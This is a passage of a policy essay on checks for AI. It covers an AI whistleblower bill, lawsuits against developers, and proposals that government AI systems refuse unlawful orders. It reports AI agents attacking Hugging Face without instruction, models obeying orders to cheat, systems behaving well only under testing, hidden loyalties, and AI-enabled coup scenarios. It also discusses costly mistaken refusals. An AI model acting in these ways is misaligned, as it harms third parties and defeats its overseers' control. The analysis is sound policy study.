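A worker who wins gets their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. But every case must start at the Labor Department, under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000.

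The standard of proof in that procedure favours the worker. She has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Employers reasonably worry that a weak employee who expects to be fired could file a report to protect her job. The worker has little time to file a complaint, however, because the airline law allows only 90 days and the bill does not extend this. If she misses that deadline, she cannot use the bill's longer limit for lawsuits, which is up to six years.

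Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model can escape its test environment. Her manager tells her to drop the subject, she informs a Senate committee, and the company fires her for "poor teamwork". She files a complaint three weeks later.

A willing department investigates and finds within 60 days that she is probably right. It orders the company to take her back at once, even if the company demands a hearing. Many companies would settle at this point, but this one might resist because a federal appeals court refused to enforce an early order of this kind in 2006. If the hearing continues past 180 days, she can keep her case with the department or take it to a federal court.

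The Labor Department could ignore a whistleblower's complaint. After 180 days without a final decision, she can sue the company in federal court and request a jury trial, and the labor secretary cannot stop her. The delay costs her half a year's salary for now, but she doesn't lose any legal rights.

The department could do her more harm by hurrying:

| Day | What the department does | What the engineer can do |
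|---|---|---|
| 10 | Investigators reject the complaint without interviewing anyone | Object within 30 days, or the rejection becomes final |
| 90 | A judge inside the department rules against her without a full hearing | Ask the department's review board to take the case |
| 140 | The board, whose members the labor secretary appoints, declines | Ask a federal appeals court to review the decision |

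The decision is now final, 40 days before she could have sued, so she will not get a jury. The appeals judges will normally work from the record the department compiled, accept its findings of fact if reasonable evidence supports them, and hear no new witnesses.

Asterisk acknowledges this weakness but argues that the department would at least have to take an official position in public. That would help journalists and Congress more than the engineer. Still, hurrying takes more effort than stalling, because officials at three stages must each act quickly and sign a decision. Congress could close the gap by letting workers go straight to court, as it did in 2010 for people who report securities fraud to the financial regulator.

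### How the same rule has worked in finance

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies. It uses nearly the same procedure, including the 180-day rule. Most workers who filed complaints under it with the Labor Department have lost. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Workers won 3.6 percent of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that went to the department's judges. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2008 that the department had ruled for workers 17 times in 1,273 complaints.

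These figures leave out settlements, and some of the complaints were surely weak. But Moberly also found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Some workers also lost because they missed the filing deadline, which was then 90 days. Congress doubled it to 180 days in 2010, but the AI bill would return to 90.

UBS, a Swiss bank, fired Trevor Murray in 2012 after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research reports. The Labor Department reached no final decision on his case within 180 days, so he sued, and in 2017 a jury awarded him about $900,000. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that he did not have to prove that the bank meant to retaliate. A year later an appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions.

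The 180-day rule worked as intended, letting Murray proceed despite the department's inaction, but he was still in court thirteen years after losing his job. An AI engineer could find another well-paid job more easily than most people, unless the dismissal deterred other developers from hiring her. If her case took as long, the danger she reported would have either caused a disaster or passed long before the verdict.

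### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. Senators Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 15 May 2025. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no activity since the bill went to committee. The House has a matching bipartisan bill, according to K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare Employee Whistleblower and Retaliation Complaints* (2025).

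In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its best chance of becoming law. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it among more than two hundred amendments that the Senate set aside for possible later use. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the final bill does not include the text, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January.

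Democrats will control that Congress, which should not hurt a bill with this mix of sponsors. Opponents of AI regulation also have less to object to than they would in a licensing law, because the bill does not tell developers how to build or release anything.

### Experts who do not work for the president

A whistleblower's report is useful only if the person who receives it can understand it. Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office, and the president had no power over its staff. This design protects experts from the president, but Congress can still stop funding them after an election, as a new Republican majority did in 1995.

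Asterisk suggests reviving the office or building a modern equivalent. The R Street Institute, which opposes most AI regulation, also favours this, and in 2023 a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed a bill to do it. Congress could also expand the science team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on its behalf. Neither office could punish a developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. Either could still tell a congressional committee whether an engineer's warning made sense.

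The essay also proposes a federally funded network of technical experts to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. It would place the network at the FTC, which set up an Office of Technology in 2023 and already works with the states on consumer cases. That was a sensible choice in May 2026, but in June the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. Commissioners who want to keep their jobs now have a reason to consider whether the president favors a state when deciding whether to help it.

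Such a commission could lend its best experts to Florida for its lawsuit against OpenAI and refuse to help California, which is also suing the company, by claiming that no one is available. Worse, a state that asks for help has to explain what it is investigating, so a hostile commission would learn about cases before they became public and could warn the company. A statute could require the commission to help on neutral terms, as the essay recommends, but a judge would struggle to tell whether the experts had done their best.

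The states could avoid this by hiring the experts together. If ten states each paid $2 million a year, they could afford 40 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each. Leading developers pay their best researchers much more, so the states would probably attract people at the start or end of a career, or those who care about the work. Congress could contribute, but the states should be able to manage without federal money, since federal officials might freeze the payments. The experts would also need access to the models, which a state can get through a subpoena once it has opened a case.

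### Suing without the government

Two state privacy laws show how much difference a private right to sue can make. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets people claim at least $1,000 from a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case over its photo-tagging software. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and he brought the first case in 2022. He won a $1.4 billion settlement from Facebook's parent company, more than twice what the private plaintiffs received. Enforcement by a determined official can be very effective, but Texans had to wait thirteen years for an attorney general to sue.

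To sue an AI developer in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Fear of a future catastrophe is normally too speculative. Congress cannot waive this requirement by giving everyone a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. A law that let any citizen sue over a missing safety report might fail for the same reason, unless the plaintiff could show that the lack of information had harmed them.

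The cost of suing also stops many good cases. Suppose a faulty model costs a million people $20 each. Nobody will hire an expert on neural networks to recover $20, although the total harm is $20 million. A class action solves this by combining the claims, but many companies' terms of service, including OpenAI's, have required American consumers to go to arbitration one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), even where state law would have made them unenforceable.

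An arbitration clause binds only people who have agreed to it. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, could therefore sue over the break-in even if OpenAI's customers have agreed to arbitration. Several members of Congress want to strengthen this kind of claim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on another House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages.

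The executive can still obstruct a private suit. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier can escape liability for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The Pentagon could therefore try to protect a favoured developer by writing a risky feature into the specifications.

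### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

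Standing will be an early problem. In federal court, the nonprofits would have to show a concrete injury that they have already suffered or are about to suffer. California's courts do not have to follow the federal rule, but since 2004 the state's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits' best argument comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, not counting time spent preparing the lawsuit.

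If the nonprofits get past that, they still have to persuade a judge to stop five companies' research. California judges can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and this one plainly would. The companies can add that the legislature considered frontier models in 2025 and, in SB 53, chose to require transparency without banning anything. The nonprofits can reply that the legislature did not declare in SB 53 that developing dangerous models is fair. The nonprofits will probably not get the halt they are asking for.

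The case could still be useful, because if it survives the first motions to dismiss, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath about the gap between their warnings and their conduct. No federal official can stop that process. A narrower claim, such as one over a specific false statement about safety, would have a much better chance of surviving those motions.

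### The price of spreading authority

Asterisk concedes that letting many people enforce AI rules will also make it harder for a future administration with a good policy to move quickly, and that some states will try foolish experiments. It argues that erring on the side of spreading power is safer for now, because nobody yet knows the right division of work between federal and state governments. It adds that there is still time to think about the long term.

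The last point is doubtful. Hashim and colleagues say that even 18 months, the delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, is a very long wait given the pace of progress. Decentralization also has a drawback that the essay barely discusses, which is that nobody may be monitoring the system as a whole. Rost rates the American system for computer-aided criminal sentencing as adequately resilient because states choose their own tools and one failure cannot bring down the rest. But no national body monitors those tools or collects reports of their errors. Although tolerable for sentencing software, this weakness is serious for a model that could attack computers in fifty states on the same day.

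The objection is strongest against powers to halt releases. If any of a thousand plaintiffs could halt one, developers would face the most cautious judge in the country every time, and a court order could delay an urgent security update as well as a dangerous model. The objection is much weaker against the whistleblower bill or a technical office for Congress. An engineer who talks to a senator does not stop a capable agency from doing its job, and may help it. Congress can therefore let many people find out about dangers and seek compensation for harm, while leaving emergency halts to a few officials whose decisions courts can review.

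Weak lawsuits are also a problem, but lawmakers can limit them. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion in damages under the Illinois privacy law, because it had scanned its workers' fingerprints without proper consent and each scan counted as a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery but kept the right to sue.

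## The proposal that government AI systems refuse unlawful orders

Whistleblower laws protect people who object to their employer's work, so they are useful only while people do that work. Government has a similar check, because a president who wants something illegal done needs officials or soldiers to do it, and any of them may refuse or tell someone. AI systems could take over many of these jobs, so some legal scholars want AI systems in sensitive government posts to refuse unlawful orders themselves.

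### Why rulers need cooperation

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Within hours of the declaration, lawmakers voted to end martial law.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons why American officials might also refuse. The law protects them from losing their jobs for refusing to break it, a later president could prosecute them, and they have their own moral and political commitments. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, but Ghiotto (2025) points out that a president's immunity does not make an order lawful, so soldiers would still have a duty to disobey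 an order to kill a political rival.

People who do not refuse an unlawful order may still tell others about it. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and the Army opened a full investigation only after a former soldier, who had heard about the massacre from others, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon a year later. The case also shows that this check is unreliable, since most of the soldiers at My Lai either took part or did nothing to stop it, and a court convicted only one of them. A president can also weaken the fear of prosecution by promising pardons.

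The more people an illegal operation needs, the more likely it is to be exposed, even if each person is unlikely to expose it. Suppose an operation needs 200 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is under 2 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know about it, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Real conspirators choose loyal colleagues, so the true figures would differ, but a ruler could make exposure much less likely without replacing everyone.

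### What changes if AI systems do the work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and then seize power without much human support. It adds that a developer could build secret loyalties into its systems, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful hacking and planning abilities to themselves. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as models get better at hacking, a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. The post gives no evidence for this, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic above.

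O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, calls government AI systems "scalable subordinates". A single system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so it could do more damage than one dishonest official. The threat of prison or a damaged reputation would not deter it, and unless rules prohibited it, its makers could build it to obey every order.

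AI has barely begun to replace the people who carry out government orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the executive branch, although the president has since told defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. Most AI systems also act only through computers, so a ruler who wants to occupy a parliament building still needs soldiers. Investigations, surveillance and hacking are much easier to automate.

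*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for a system that breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the person it serves. A henchman may obey many laws, but only to avoid getting caught, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the staff it deceived meant no harm, and the state may be immune.

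### How current models respond to bad instructions

There is little public evidence on how current models respond to unlawful orders from officials. The closest experiment, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025) by Nils Köbis and co-authors, tested ordinary cheating. People and language models reported dice rolls on someone else's behalf, with more money for higher numbers. The models were far more likely than the people to obey an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Adding explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. Misreporting dice rolls is very different from joining a coup, and the models tested are now old, but the result suggests that developers have to design models to refuse.

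Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, a commentary on a court case about officials' use of AI, likewise calls language models "ill-suited to push back on misguided or malign instructions". Models can also break the law when nobody wants them to, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. An honest official who tries to buy a law-abiding system may therefore get one that breaks the law.

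Some developers are trying to build refusals into their models. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape Claude's character compares the model to the soldiers and officials whose help a power grab has traditionally needed. It says Claude should refuse to help with a power grab even if Anthropic requests it. But a developer's written aim is weak evidence of what a model will do under pressure, especially since users keep finding ways around safeguards.

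### How a law-following system would work

O'Keefe and co-authors propose that AI systems serve their users loyally but only within the law. They are most confident about using the idea in government, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent, and less sure about private companies. Programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, because today's models can read laws and court rulings directly.

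Such a system would not have to obey every law. The proposal gives priority to the Constitution, the central parts of criminal law and basic rules against injuring people. It would also let the system sometimes do things that may turn out to be illegal, because the law is often unclear and the system would otherwise refuse a great deal of ordinary work.

The proposal leaves open how the system should judge whether a doubtful order is lawful. The system could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would tie its judgement to a human authority. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. Or the system could follow the executive's own lawyers, as most officials do.

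What the system should do after it refuses is also unsettled. At a minimum, it should say openly that it is refusing, because a system that pretended to obey would be dangerous in other ways. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether it could also alert Congress automatically. An automatic alert would replace some of the leaks that are lost when AI replaces human officials, but a false alarm could expose a legitimate secret operation.

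### Three orders

The three ways of judging an order give different results in three hypothetical cases.

| How the system judges the order | Kill a political rival | Cancel research grants despite a court order | Run surveillance that government lawyers have approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reading of the law | Refuses | Refuses | Unpredictable |
| A prediction of how courts would rule | Refuses | May go ahead if it expects the government to win its appeal | Has little to go on if no court will hear the case |
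| The executive's lawyers | Refuses, unless they approve the killing | Follows their reading of the court order | Goes ahead |

O'Keefe and co-authors imagine a president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election opponent. The killing would be murder whether or not anyone could prosecute the president, so a law-following system should refuse. The president's best chance of getting the systems to comply would be to hide the purpose. One system could find out the opponent's travel plans while another looked for flaws in a car's software, and neither task would look unusual. Officials could also tell the system that the target was a terrorist. Human subordinates fall for such tricks too, but they may discuss their work over lunch or see the target on the news. A system that handles each task separately, with no memory of the others, would be less likely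 to work out the plan.

**An order that a district court has blocked.** Suppose a judge has barred an agency from cancelling certain research grants. The government has appealed, and an official tells the AI system that makes the payments to cancel the grants anyway. The agency must obey the injunction during the appeal. If the system only predicted the final outcome, it might correctly expect the government to win, and so cancel the grants months too early. Its designers should therefore have it obey any injunction in force, whatever it expects to happen on appeal.

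The system also has to be informed of the injunction. Officials control what information it receives, so it would need a direct connection to court records. Even with that connection, an AI system could cancel 10,000 grants in minutes, before any recipient could reach a judge, while staff might take weeks. A mandatory delay before large, irreversible actions might protect people as much as the system's ability to read a court order.

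If every government AI system obeyed every injunction at once, district judges would become much more powerful. O'Keefe and co-authors worry about a single judge changing how all these systems interpret the law. They suggest that three district judges, chosen at random nationwide, should hear such disputes first.

**Executive-branch lawyers may call an order lawful.** The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the rest of the executive, might approve a programme for searching Americans' messages. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes executive-branch lawyers' key role in making sure policy is lawful, but these lawyers can also make a doubtful policy look lawful. In 2002 the office approved brutal interrogation methods, including waterboarding, and two years later withdrew its main memo on torture. Human officials had relied on its advice,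 so human refusal is weak in this case too.

If the system always accepts the office's opinions, a president can overcome any refusal by appointing willing lawyers. If it rejects them, it may intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and co-authors leave that constitutional question open. Having the system predict how courts would rule may not help, because some disputes about executive power never reach a judge. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who wrote a scenario about the arrival of very advanced AI, suggest that military systems could stay out of truly ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. That works only if the military still has enough soldiers.

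A reasonable compromise would be for the system to stop until a named official signs the order and Congress's intelligence committees receive the legal opinion. The president could still go ahead, but at least one person would have to take responsibility and risk prosecution by a later administration.

### What the executive still controls

The proposal depends on the government choosing a system that refuses unlawful orders, and the executive buys the systems and writes the contracts. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" does not, on its face, rule out a system that refuses only unlawful uses, but the Pentagon and the supplier would still have to agree on who decides what is lawful. A president who wanted a system that would carry out unlawful orders could choose a more compliant supplier or ask for a special version. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the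 company has others for specialized uses. The government could also take a model whose weights are public and train it not to refuse.

Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, object that dependence on private AI moves policy decisions from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, with no public input. A company might privately agree with the government that its AI will refuse orders to murder or to defy a court, and then remove that refusal at the next contract renewal without telling anyone.

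### A duty to buy law-following systems

Congress could require the AI systems the government buys to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and co-authors suggest requiring AI systems to pass a test of how reliably they follow the law before they take on sensitive government roles. They also suggest letting people sue the federal government if a lawless system harms them, and letting courts cancel a regulatory decision that came from one. More ambitiously, Congress could require agencies to run AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified systems.

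CAISI would be a poor choice to test whether the president's own systems refuse unlawful orders, because it works for the president. The law would also have to require new tests after major changes, since officials could otherwise have a supplier retrain an approved system. A system that can detect when it is being tested might refuse unlawful orders during the test but follow them once deployed.

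Lawsuits and court-ordered cancellation are a useful fallback because they can begin without the executive's help. But victims have to find out that an AI system was involved, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter note that such systems may act online without revealing that they belong to the government.

### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe's later proposal would have Congress approve individual AI systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would first ban the use of advanced AI for functions such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. An agency could develop and test a system for one of these functions, but before the agency could put it into service, the president would have to send Congress a description of it, its test results and its safeguards. Both houses would then have to pass an ordinary law allowing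 that system. They could limit who used it or set an expiry date.

One of O'Keefe's examples shows why an AI system's ability to follow the law is not enough. In the example, a system combines data that agencies lawfully collected, finds thousands of undetected crimes, and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use the system against opponents and spare allies. Each investigation might be legal, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out. Before approving such a system, Congress could require it to search everyone's records by the same rules.

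The proposal sets the right default, because if Congress deadlocks, the ban stays in force and the president does not get the system. Under the opposite default, the president could veto any attempt to stop a system. But the president could also veto the original ban, and a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever the White House sent it. Officials could also keep a system in "testing" for years while using its results. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent this, which may be optimistic, since officials have renamed funding freezes to get around court orders.

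Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe models these penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. The Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under that law, which is a discouraging precedent. The threat to suppliers is more credible because a large company expects to outlast an administration, and its lawyers will worry that the next attorney general might prosecute.

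Congress may be unable to do this work. It often fails to pass budgets on time, and a slow approval process could leave American agencies behind those of rival countries. O'Keefe considers the concern reasonable but thinks automation without more oversight would be disastrous. He proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, some working for the majority party and some for the minority. Restricting the ban to a few dangerous functions would also help, since a weather forecasting agency, for example, would need no approval.

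### Logs that outsiders can inspect

An AI system can record every order it receives and every action it takes, which is more than any human official does. The record is useful only if the officials giving the orders cannot erase it. The president can dismiss inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, and in January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen in one night. So the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a safer place to keep a copy.

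The executive would object to sending classified records outside its control. To partly address this, the system could send the office a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that reveals nothing about the log's contents but changes if anyone alters it. If a judge or committee later obtained the full log, the office could check whether officials had edited it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise other possibilities, such as automatic updates to congressional committees and separate AI systems that audit government ones without revealing sensitive information.

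Fingerprints would make a missing day obvious, whereas people outside the government currently can't tell when an official deletes a file they never knew existed. Officials could still withhold a log altogether, or do the worst things on a system with no log.

### Objections

A private company that trains a model to refuse the government gives its employees power that nobody elected them to hold. This is why O'Keefe and co-authors think law is a better standard than a company's values. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that developers were imposing their politics on users. Statutes, by contrast, are written by elected legislators, and courts settle disputes about what they mean. Still, a company has to turn the law into training, and it could favour one reading or give the model a hidden loyalty to the company's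 leaders. Published tests would limit the first problem. Researchers at Forethought recommend auditing for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could disable the government.

Mistaken refusals could get people killed. Suppose a military system receives a million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. It refuses 95 of those, but it wrongly refuses one lawful order in every thousand, or about 1,000 orders. More than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon stop taking them seriously. Some of the mistakes might come during an attack, and an enemy could provoke them, for example by putting hospital markings on a missile launcher.

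This is a strong argument against letting every weapon refuse orders on legal grounds, but it applies much less to domestic surveillance or prosecutions, where a day's delay is usually tolerable. In combat, a commander could immediately override a refusal under their own name, leaving a record for later review. The executive would still make the decision, but it would again depend on a person who could refuse or go to prison.

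*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the more general criticism that nobody can foresee enough to design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance. It proposes that courts instead adapt the existing law on people who act for others, case by case. That approach suits businesses, which often sue each other, but works badly for secret government programmes, whose victims may never find out enough to sue.

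The most serious difficulty is that rulers can change the law. A law-following system would enforce a repressive statute more thoroughly than people would, since it would never ignore a case out of sympathy. An Institute for Law & AI workshop in August 2025 discussed this risk as "perfect enforcement". South Korea's special forces commander resisted an order that was probably illegal, and a system trained only to follow the law would refuse such orders in place of people. But many of the officials who have quietly frustrated bad governments were breaking valid laws, and replacing them with such a system would end that resistance.

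Hungary's media regulator did not need an unlawful order to refuse to renew Klubrádió's contract, and an AI system that followed Hungarian law would also have refused. The system could have rejected the statute, as the EU's highest court later did, only if its designers had told it to put EU law first. The Hungarian government, as the customer, might not have wanted that.
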